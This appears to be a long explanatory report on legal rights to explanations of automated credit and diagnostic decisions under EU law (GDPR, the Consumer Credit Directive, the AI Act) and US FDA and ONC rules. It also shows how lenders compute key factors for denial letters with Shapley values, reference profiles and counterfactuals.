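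Under the court's ruling, an organization that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The court found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret would be compromised, without weighing the interests in each case. The organization's interests can't justify refusing all information. The court didn't decide how to balance the interests for a scoring model, so a credit bureau may still be able to keep its exact weights secret.

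### The new Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies whenever a check on a consumer's ability to repay "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an underwriter takes part, so the argument over "solely" does not arise. The consumer may then ask the lender for human intervention. This includes the right to obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision, to give her point of view, and to request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

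A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay. Where applicable, it must also tell her that the assessment used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. The article doesn't require the lender to include its reasons in that message, so an applicant who never asks may never learn them. US applicants are better off on this point, although no US federal rule described so far gives them a right to human review.

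Article 18 also bars lenders from using sensitive data, such as health information, or social networks as a source in the assessment, and requires them to document their procedures and the information they used. A faithful explanation that listed the applicant's social media posts as a factor would therefore reveal a breach. Article 13 requires lenders to tell consumers when an offer is personalized through automated processing, but the directive doesn't require them to explain how they arrived at the offer.

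The rules cover loans of up to €100,000, including many small and interest-free ones, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026). They do not cover mortgages, and most existing contracts stay under the old rules.

Like any directive, this one needs national legislation before an applicant can rely on it against a private bank. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass it, and most missed the deadline. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 (listed in Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*). On 1 October it took the next step against the 16 that had still not reported complete legislation, including France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Ireland, and gave them two months to respond (full list in Infobae's *Bruselas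 da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas* (2026)). Germany, Austria, Belgium, Greece, Lithuania, Finland and Sweden were on the January list but not the October one.

Ireland has since introduced regulations that apply from 20 November, as Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains. Austria's act took effect on the same day. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The New Consumer Credit Law Amendment Act 2026 (VerKRÄG 2026)* (2026) notes that the directive fully harmonizes the law, so countries may not, in principle, add their own rules, even in consumers' favor. Spain's government had approved only a first draft of its bill when the Commission acted.

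France shows why such lists need to be read carefully. *Mapping EU Legislation*, from the regulatory information company Vixio, records that France fully transposed the directive in September 2025, yet the Commission still counted France as late in October 2026. The Commission counts a country as late until its government reports complete legislation, so a late country may already have some of the rules in force.

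### The AI Act: two routes to "high-risk"

Most of the duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection.

When medical software is high-risk under the AI Act, it is usually because of product safety law. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an independent body before sale. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws, and it requires such an assessment for most software that informs a diagnosis. A few health uses are instead listed as high-risk in Annex III, including systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

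The route determines both the starting date and whether the person affected can demand an explanation. The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed both. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, before the first deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

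| System | Route | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Article 86 explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Diagnosis software assessed as a medical device | Annex I | 2 August 2028 | No |

Article 13 covers what the developer must tell the deployer, the Act's term for an organization that uses the system, such as a bank or hospital. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. It must come with instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A clinician needs this information, and a list of key factors leaves it out. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the article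 does not oblige every developer to build a key-factor display.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. A developer can make all of this possible, but a tired clinician may still not do it.

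Article 86 gives a person affected by a significant decision the right to a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and the role a high-risk system played in it. The right applies when a deployer based the decision on the system's output and the person considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It is broader than Article 22 because it applies even when a human made the final decision. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

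Although Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, it depends on the high-risk classification that the Omnibus postponed, so applicants shouldn't count on it before 2 December 2027. Even then, Article 111 largely exempts systems already in use until their developers significantly change the design, so a bank could keep an old scoring model outside the Act for years. The simplest models may also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

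### One applicant and one patient

Suppose the woman with the score of 596 lives in Dublin and applies for a €12,000 car loan in December 2026, and the bank refuses. The bank must tell her without delay that it refused the loan and that it used automated processing. She can immediately ask the bank to explain the assessment, hear her side and review the decision, even though an underwriter signed the refusal. She can also request her data under the GDPR, and the bank normally has a month to answer. If the bank had refused her because of a credit bureau's score that almost always determines whether it lends, she could ask the bureau for the logic behind that score.

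An applicant refused a loan in Madrid would have to rely mainly on the GDPR, unless Spain had passed its law implementing the Consumer Credit Directive by then. The bank could reply that its underwriter made the decision, and she would have to cite SCHUFA to argue that the credit score had already decided the matter. Article 86 of the AI Act could strengthen her position from December 2027 if Spain were still late. Article 86 would probably add little for an applicant in Dublin, since the Consumer Credit Directive already gives her a right to an explanation. It could matter more to someone who wants a mortgage.

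The patient with suspected pneumonia has fewer rights to an explanation. If the clinician weighs the suggestion and makes the diagnosis herself, Article 22 does not apply, and the hospital can argue that Article 15(1)(h) doesn't either. The patient might argue that the department almost always follows the software, as banks followed SCHUFA's scores, but the CJEU has not extended its reasoning to medicine. He can still ask the hospital for his data now, including the X-ray and blood results. If the hospital stored the software's estimated probability of pneumonia, he can probably ask for that too, because the court treated CK's credit profile as data she could obtain.

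From 2 August 2028, the software's developer must give the hospital the information Article 13 requires, but the patient gets no matching right to it. Article 86 doesn't apply either, because the software is high-risk as a medical device and is not listed in Annex III. If the department also used a listed system to decide how long he could safely wait, he could ask the hospital to explain that decision, but not the diagnosis.

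## What US rules require of software that suggests a diagnosis

Federal rules on diagnostic software mostly concern what the clinician can see, and they do not give the patient a notice like the one a refused borrower receives. A lender must give accurate reasons whatever model it uses, but a developer of diagnostic software can choose not to explain a suggestion. If the developer does explain it well enough, the software may not count as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale, then do not apply.

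This choice comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes decision-support software from the legal definition of a device if the software meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. It replaced a version dated 6 January and is not binding on the agency or developers.

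### The four criteria

Software must meet all four to stay outside the definition:

1. Its purpose must not include acquiring, processing or analyzing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose must be to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
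3. Its purpose must be to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose must be to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

The software that suggested pneumonia for the man with a cough fails the first criterion because it analyzes his chest X-ray, so it is a device no matter how good its list of key factors is. If the developer changed it to read the radiologist's written report instead, "shadow in the lower right lung" would count as medical information, as would the patient's temperature and white cell count.

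Repeated measurements can also turn information into a pattern. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum and gives examples instead of a numerical cutoff. Five successive intervals between heartbeats, taken from a portable monitor, already count as a pattern.

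The second criterion covers the kind of information that clinicians may discuss with each other or with patients. Well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks or peer-reviewed research, must support the information's relevance to the patient's care. If a model found that the hour of arrival helps to predict pneumonia, its developer would struggle to fit that input under the criterion until research had established the connection. The exemption therefore favors inputs that clinicians can judge from their training over unexpected patterns.

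Under the third criterion, software may offer a list of possible diagnoses or treatments, even a ranked one, but it must not replace or direct the clinician's judgment. It must also make its recommendations to a professional. The same software sold to patients would be a device, even if it showed the same explanation.

### What the clinician should be told

The FDA recommends meeting the fourth criterion by giving the clinician several kinds of information, either in the software or in its labeling. Developers may take another approach if it also enables independent review. The right-hand column below applies the recommendations to an invented version of the pneumonia software that reads the radiologist's report.

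| What to disclose | For the pneumonia software |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended user and patient population | Helps physicians assess adults with a cough who are in no immediate danger |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and the data quality needed | Radiologist's report, temperature and white cell count, all from the past 24 hours |
| General approach behind the recommendations | A statistical model fitted to the records of past patients |
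| Data used for development and validation | 40,000 adults at six hospitals, broken down by age, sex and ethnicity, with different patients in each dataset |
| Results of validation studies | Accuracy overall, and the groups in which it was poor or untested |
| Relevant facts about this patient, and what is unknown | The three findings, with a warning that the radiologist had no earlier X-ray for comparison |

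Only the last row is about the man himself, and a key-factor list would go there. The FDA also wants this part of the output to show missing, corrupted or unexpected data. If his white cell count was unreadable and the software substituted an average, the clinician would need to know, but a list of the most influential findings might not show it. Most of the other rows resemble the instructions that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

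The FDA adds that clinicians will find it easier to review a recommendation if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a guideline. It wants the most useful information shown first and further detail available on request, because too much information can overwhelm a clinician. Developers should describe the basis for a recommendation "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". Unlike a lender, however, a developer can keep a trade secret if it lets the FDA regulate the software as a device.

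### When there is no time to check

The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task can meet the fourth criterion, because an explanation doesn't help a clinician who has no time to read it. One of its examples is a program that uses a radiologist's reported findings and other admission information to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke center. The program doesn't analyze the scan itself, but it is still a device because its output is specific and time-critical, and adding a list of key factors would not change its status.

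The FDA's reasoning takes into account automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to miss something because the software did not prompt her. The agency considers this bias worse under time pressure, when she can't weigh other information. Key factors can help mainly with wrong advice, because when the software fails to suggest pneumonia in a patient who has it, there may be no list of key factors on the screen to make her suspicious.

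The test depends on the task the developer intends the software for, not on how busy a particular clinician is. A tool intended for unhurried assessments can stay outside device regulation even if a rushed doctor looks at its screen for only five seconds. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion. Experiments are needed to find out whether clinicians catch wrong suggestions in practice.

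### What changed after 2022

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter about software that gave only one answer. Software failed the third criterion if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, or a risk score for a particular disease. The agency warned that automation bias was more likely when software presented a single output than when it offered several options.

In the 2026 guidance, a specific diagnostic or treatment output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. This is called enforcement discretion. The software remains a device in the agency's reading of the law, and the agency could change its policy later. The guidance pairs each example with changes that would bring the software back under oversight, including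 these:

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA keeps its oversight if the software instead |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or adds genetic data of no established relevance |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
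| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyzes the image to produce the findings |

The guidance also covers software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Such software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA doesn't say how improbable they must be, or how a developer should establish this for each patient. A cough, a fever and a shadow on the lung usually suggest pneumonia, but they can have other causes. If the software shows only "probable pneumonia" instead of a ranked list, the clinician has to think of those other causes herself. The 2026 guidance omits the earlier warning about single outputs and gives no evidence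 that the warning was wrong.

In 2022 the FDA held that software supporting time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, but it now considers time pressure mainly under the fourth. The correction of 29 January deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the 6 January version, although several examples still cite both criteria. The change doesn't exempt urgent software that gives a single answer, because enforcement discretion applies only if the software meets the fourth criterion.

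### Two tools that suggest follow-up

The FDA guidance includes examples of two software programs that do nearly the same job. Each lists follow-up options for a clinician who has time to consider them, but only one is a device.

The program that is not regulated is for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. It uses a patient's age and average daily steps to suggest options such as an office visit, a chest scan or a breathing test. The clinician sees both inputs, the date of the measurement and a plain-language account of how the algorithm uses the inputs. She also sees how the patient's averages compare with those of people of similar age and disease severity. The program warns her about missing days or highly variable measurements. It is not regulated because she can follow the reasoning from the patient's data to the suggestion and disagree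 with it at any point.

The program that counts as a device suggests follow-up after a woman's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the latest mammography report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly states its purpose and intended users. The FDA finds three things missing:

- The clinician can't tell which information from the record or the report the software considers.
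- She doesn't know whether the developer used independent data for validation, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity.
- She has nothing to help her understand the "key variables" that influenced the recommendations.

The deciding fact here is that the clinician can't see what the recommendation is based on. This is the closest the guidance comes to calling for key factors. But the FDA bases its conclusion on the three omissions "taken together", so a list of key variables alone might not have been enough. With only that list, the clinician still wouldn't know whether the 100,000 cases resembled her own patients.

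A second pair of examples confirms that software must do more than name its inputs to avoid regulation as a device. Two programs, one for cancer and one for depression, rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for results relevant to the patient. Both identify the facts they take from the medical record. The cancer program also gives the clinician the full study reports and marks the studies that best match the patient, and the FDA does not regulate it as a device. The depression program does neither, and it also leaves out considerations such as warnings on the drug labels, so it is a device.

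### Can a model nobody understands meet the fourth criterion?

Some models, including many large neural networks, have internal logic that nobody can state, not even the developer. The FDA doesn't directly say whether such a model can meet the fourth criterion, and its guidance supports arguments on both sides.

One argument for allowing software whose logic the developer can't state is that the statute requires the basis of the recommendations and doesn't mention the software's internal workings. The FDA accepts "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a general approach that a developer might describe, and says the description "could" include the logic or methods. It objects to the mammogram program because information is missing, not because the developer trained it on a large dataset. A developer could supply the inputs, the make-up of the data and an estimate of the key variables without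 being able to state the model's logic. Doctors also prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood, because trials have shown that they work.

Good results in trials don't let a clinician review an individual diagnosis, though. If she accepts "probable pneumonia" because the software was right in 94% of validation cases, she is relying on the software, and the fourth criterion is supposed to keep her from relying primarily on it. She needs some connection between the patient's findings and the suggestion. All three of the FDA's examples of software that meets the criterion provide that connection, through a practice guideline, published studies or a comparison with similar patients, and none involves a model whose logic nobody can state.

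A faithful list of key factors could provide the connection. An unfaithful one, like the list that left out the portable X-ray machine, would lead the clinician to believe she had reviewed the basis for the suggestion when she had not. Usability testing wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures only whether clinicians understand the list. The guidance does not recommend testing whether the list matches the model. The comments to Regulation B, by contrast, require a lender's reasons to be accurate.

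The stronger reading is that an opaque model can qualify, but only if the developer gives the clinician something they can actually check. A developer could reasonably argue that a model qualifies if it has five familiar inputs, good validation data and key factors that the developer has tested against the model. The argument is much weaker for a model that draws on thousands of entries in a medical record, because no clinician could check how those entries combined to produce the suggestion.

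### Source attributes: information about the tool

Other federal rules apply through a voluntary program that certifies electronic health record systems, which hospitals and doctors use to keep patients' files. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the program. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, gives providers financial reasons to use certified systems. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having one, according to survey data cited in The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

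In a rule known as HTI-1, ONC (2024) revised the certification requirements for decision-support tools. Developers of certified systems had until 31 December 2024 to provide "source attributes", which are facts about a tool's origin, design and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) list many of them, including:

- who developed and funded the tool
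- what it produces, its intended use and the uses that are out of scope
- which data the developer used to train and test it
- how valid and fair it is in local data
- how often someone checks and updates it.

Users must be able to access a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The rule also applies to tools that don't suggest diagnoses. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes its definition of a predictive tool, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Developers don't have to include such tools in their certified systems, but if they do, they must give users enough information to judge whether the tools are fair, valid and appropriate.

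In a comment letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared source attributes to a nutrition label. Like a label, they describe the product and not its effect on one person. A clinician can learn from them that the developer tested the pneumonia software only on adults, but not that a raised white cell count affected this man's result. Key factors explain the individual result but don't show how the software was tested. If the patient were nine years old, a clinician who saw three sensible findings on the screen would have no way to know from them that nobody had tested the software on children.

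### ONC has finalized their removal

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the source-attribute requirements, which it also calls "model card" requirements. The proposal was part of HTI-5, a larger plan to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The plan drew more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association, whose members use these tools, asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged.

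ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 criteria instead of 34. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule still deletes the duties to support source attributes and to let users access and modify them, as well as the requirements for managing the risks of predictive tools. The old requirements formally remain in place until these changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

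National Law Review reports that one of ONC's reasons was that developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is a weak reason to remove it, because developers bear the cost of providing it and clinicians seeing patients are not its only possible readers. A hospital committee may need the training data and validation results once, before deciding whether to switch a tool on, and that use would barely show in a count of clinicians' clicks.

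ONC still allows developers to publish source attributes, but hospitals that want them will have to rely on contracts, and The Legal 500 advises providers to review theirs. Commenters on the proposal warned that features removed from certification could return as paid extras. Developers who want to stay outside device regulation have another reason to keep disclosing, because the FDA's recommendations under the fourth criterion cover much of the same information. That reason doesn't apply to the developer of the software that reads the man's X-ray, because its product is a device regardless of what it discloses.

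## Computing the key factors

A lender that scores applicants with a model can work out its key factors in five steps:

1. Group the model's inputs into factors that a person can understand.
2. Choose a reference profile to compare the applicant with.
3. Compute how much each factor contributed to the gap between the applicant's output and the reference profile's output.
4. Rank the factors by contribution.
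5. Translate the top few into written reasons.

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide from a US research organization, describes much the same process, though lenders seem more often to compute contributions for single inputs first and then group them. People make choices in every step except 3 and 4, which are calculations, so two careful lenders with the same model can send the same applicant different letters.

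### Reading reasons off a scorecard

On a points scorecard, the calculation is a subtraction. The woman who scored 596 lost 40 points for missed payments because the scorecard gave her 40 fewer points for that factor than it gave the reference borrower. A model of this kind is additive:

score = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, x₁ to xₙ are the factors, and each g converts one factor into points. Factor k contributes gₖ for the applicant minus gₖ for the reference profile. No other factor appears in that subtraction, so the applicant's income cannot change how many points she loses for missed payments.

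*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how a lender calculates the points. The lender sorts past borrowers into categories and gives each category a "weight of evidence", which is the natural logarithm of the percentage of defaulters in that category divided by the percentage of borrowers who repaid in it. Suppose 30% of defaulters had used more than 80% of their card limits, against 10% of borrowers who repaid. That category's weight of evidence is ln 3, or about 1.1. A regression then multiplies this by a coefficient that allows for overlap with the other factors.

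Everyone in a category gets the same points for it. Using 85% of a card limit lowers the score as much for someone with a fifteen-year credit file and no missed payments as for someone with a two-year file and several. This makes the reasons for a score easy to identify, but it may misjudge people, because heavy card use could be a worse sign in someone with a short record. A model that accounts for this difference has an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on another.

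### Grouping the inputs

Machine-learning models often have many inputs that measure nearly the same thing. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant with eight harmful inputs. Four of them count late payments on bank or store cards over the past 30 or 90 days, and they contribute 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 to the gap. The other four contribute 0.1 each: two measures of card use, total unsecured debt and a recent bankruptcy. A letter with room for four reasons would list late card payments four times. Adding together the contributions of similar inputs gives 0.7 for late payments and 0.2 for card use, which leaves room in the letter for the debt and the bankruptcy.

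According to FinRegLab, lenders that look for correlated inputs treat a correlation as a reason to discuss grouping the inputs, but not as enough to justify it. Some lenders also avoid ratios such as debt to income, because the debt comes from a credit report and the income from tax records or bank statements. An applicant who reads "debt-to-income ratio" can't tell which record to check. In *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation*, Chen (2018) hypothesized that people would find directly measured inputs, such as salary, more intuitive than inputs derived from several others, but did not test this.

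Some inputs have to stay together because one is calculated from the others. Card utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing the balance but not the other two gives the model a borrower who could not exist. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat all three as one block. This makes the result vaguer, since a large contribution from "revolving credit" doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

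### Why interactions make this harder

Suppose a man applies to another lender, whose model includes an interaction. He has high utilization (U), a seriously late payment (a delinquency, D), and a short credit history (H). The reference profile has none of these problems. The model outputs the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The lender denies anyone whose log-odds are more than 1.0 above the reference profile's.

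| Problems in the file | Log-odds above the reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Approve |
| U | 1.0 | Approve |
| D | 0.6 | Approve |
| H | 0.3 | Approve |
| U and D | 1.6 | Deny |
| U and H | 2.1 | Deny |
| D and H | 0.9 | Approve |
| U, D and H | 2.7 | Deny |

If the reference borrower has a 5% chance of default, the cutoff is at about 12.5% and this applicant is at about 44%.

A short history adds 0.3 to a clean file but 1.1 to a file with high utilization, so no single number describes its effect. The extra 0.8 appears only when a file has both problems, and nothing in the model assigns it to either one.

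The lender could start from the reference profile and switch in the applicant's factors one at a time. That gives U 1.0, D 0.6 and H 0.3, so a letter with two reasons would list utilization and delinquency. These numbers add up to 1.9, leaving 0.8 of the gap unexplained. If the lender instead starts from the applicant and switches his factors back one at a time, it gets U 1.8, D 0.6 and H 1.1. The letter would then list utilization and short history, and the total is 3.5 because this method counts the 0.8 twice.

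### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory, that of dividing a sum several players earn together. His method goes through every order in which the players could join, records what each player adds on joining, and averages those amounts for each player. The applicant's three factors can be ordered in six ways.

| Order of switching | U adds | D adds | H adds |
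|---|---|---|---|
| U, D, H | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| U, H, D | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| D, U, H | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| D, H, U | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| H, U, D | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| H, D, U | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 2.7, the whole gap. The two reasons are utilization and short history. The method splits the extra 0.8 equally, adding 0.4 to the 1.0 for utilization and 0.4 to the 0.3 for short history.

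The general formula groups together orders that give the same comparison:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here φₖ is the Shapley value of factor k, n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set. |S| is the number of factors in the set, and v(S) is the output once those factors are switched. With three factors, the first bracket is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one factor and 1/3 when it has two. For utilization this gives 1.0/3 + 1.0/6 + 1.8/6 + 1.8/3 = 1.4. Shapley showed that this is the only way of dividing the total that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a factor that never changes the output gets a share of zero.

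The formula doesn't say what v means for a credit model, where a factor can't simply be absent. In the widely used method SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output over people who share the applicant's values for the factors in S. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a simpler choice for credit denials. They work at the bank Wells Fargo, and they adapted a method called baseline Shapley:

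v(S) = f(applicant's values for S, reference values for the rest) − f(reference)

Here f is the model's output, so the lender only has to run its own model on mixtures of two files. Three factors require eight runs, as in the table of decisions. Twenty factors require about a million runs, which Nair and colleagues consider practical. For more than twenty factors, they recommend merging related inputs.

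They demonstrated the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. One applicant had an 85.8% predicted chance of default, against 1.6% for the reference profile. Three inputs about late payments contributed 1.85, 0.98 and 1.71, a total of 4.54. When the researchers treated the three as one factor, its Shapley value was 4.48. This small difference didn't change the ranking, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that summing the values of single inputs doesn't generally give the same result as computing one value for the group. A lender that groups inputs afterwards should check whether computing the group values directly would change its rankings.

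Shanklin and colleagues question whether splitting joint effects between factors suits a denial letter. In their example, high utilization and short history together raise the log-odds by 4 but have no effect separately, while delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The interacting factors have Shapley values of 2 each, so a letter with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

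Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor. A lender can easily compute both rankings, and where they disagree, it has good reason to list more factors.

### The smallest change that wins approval

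For a counterfactual explanation, the lender looks for the smallest change that gets the applicant under the cutoff. Here, that change is lowering his utilization to the reference level, which reduces his log-odds to 0.9 above the reference and gets him approved. Removing only the delinquency would leave his log-odds 2.1 above the reference, and lengthening only his credit history would leave them 1.6 above, so he would still be denied with either change alone.

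He could also get approved by fixing both the delinquency and the history, which leaves exactly 1.0. But that takes two factors instead of one, and he can't make his history lengthen any faster. With numerical inputs, someone has to define "smallest" by deciding, for example, whether ten percentage points of utilization is a bigger change than six more months of history. Nair and colleagues suggest that a lender could search only among the inputs that applicants can change. This applicant would clear the boundary between approval and denial by only 0.1, and they warn that the boundary is uncertain because a lender estimates it from data.

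He could not have learned any of this from the Shapley values. Suppose a different lender's model adds 1.4 for high utilization, 0.6 for delinquency and 0.7 for short history. His Shapley values and letter would be the same as from the first lender. But if he lowers his utilization, the other two factors still add 1.3, and this lender refuses him again.

### Choosing the reference profile

All the results so far compare the applicant with a borrower who has none of his problems. The lender also approves people who have some of those problems, and it could use any of them as the reference profile. Changing the reference profile changes the contributions, even though the applicant and the model stay the same.

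| Problems in the reference profile | Its log-odds above a clean file | U | D | H | Top reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | U, H |
| H | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 | U, D |
| D and H | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | U |
| U | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | H, D |

A problem that the applicant shares with the reference profile does not appear among the key factors. For example, if an applicant with high credit utilization is compared with a borrower who was barely approved despite high utilization, the list omits utilization, even if lowering it is the only single change that would get the applicant the loan.

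SHAP software often compares the applicant with a random sample of the data used to develop the model. FinRegLab reports that many lenders use approved applicants instead, because the letter has to explain a denial. Others compare with everyone who applied, or with the highest score the model can give. Using the highest score is practical because it stays the same when the lender moves its cutoff. The two example methods in the comments to Regulation B leave lenders a similar choice.

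Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff, since the letter should show where the applicant fell short of approval, not how he differs from an excellent borrower. That is a good reason, but people near the cutoff have their own problems, which can hide the applicant's, as the last row of the table shows. Averaging over many such people helps. If half the reference borrowers have only a short history and half have only high utilization, the applicant's contributions are U 0.9, D 0.6 and H 0.55, so utilization ranks first again.

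### How often the choice matters

Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect on gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. They simulated credit files from their own risk formula, so they knew each applicant's true risk. They set the cutoff to decline the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs, they computed baseline Shapley values for 400 declined applicants, comparing each with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed and averaging the results.

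The researchers chose the 50 either at random from those who had just passed or by taking the ones most similar to the declined applicant. They measured similarity by how often the trees sorted two people into the same final group. Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. Replacing the model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same random references, changed the leading reason for 7%.

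One applicant had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of her card limit. The randomly chosen references also used 53% on average, but only about half had any late account. Measured against these references, delinquency contributed 1.87 and revolving credit −0.07. The similar references all had late accounts but used only 27% of their limits. Measured against them, revolving credit contributed the most, at 1.14, and delinquency's contribution fell to 0.61. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large.

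Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of her file counted against her by 0.40 when measured against the random references. This happened because the researchers had built an interaction into the risk formula under which a young file lowers the risk of people with high utilization. A letter that listed "length of credit history" would have been faithful to the model, but she would almost certainly have taken it to mean that her history was too short.

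The 32% comes from a simulated population with deliberately strong interactions, so the figure at a real lender may be lower or higher. Sudjianto and Burakov also analyzed 9,443 real files of people with home-equity credit lines. Delinquency was the leading reason for 39% of declines and revolving debt for 32%, but they had to set their own cutoff for declines and had no denial letters to compare with. Contributions add up exactly to the gap whichever references a lender uses, so a correct total isn't evidence that the lender chose them well.

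The same work distinguishes a factor's contribution to a score from the information it adds about default once the other factors are known. Installment loan debt looked informative by itself, at 0.68 on the researchers' scale, but added only 0.01 to the other factors because they already reflected the same financial stress. This added value would help an analyst decide which inputs a model needs, but it is not a reason for a denial, which has to explain the score the applicant actually got.

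### From ranking to wording

Only factors that raised the applicant's risk can be reasons for denying him. For the man with three problems, a letter with room for four reasons would list all three. With room for only two, it would leave out the delinquency because it contributed 0.1 less than the short history, though a slightly different reference profile could reverse their order.

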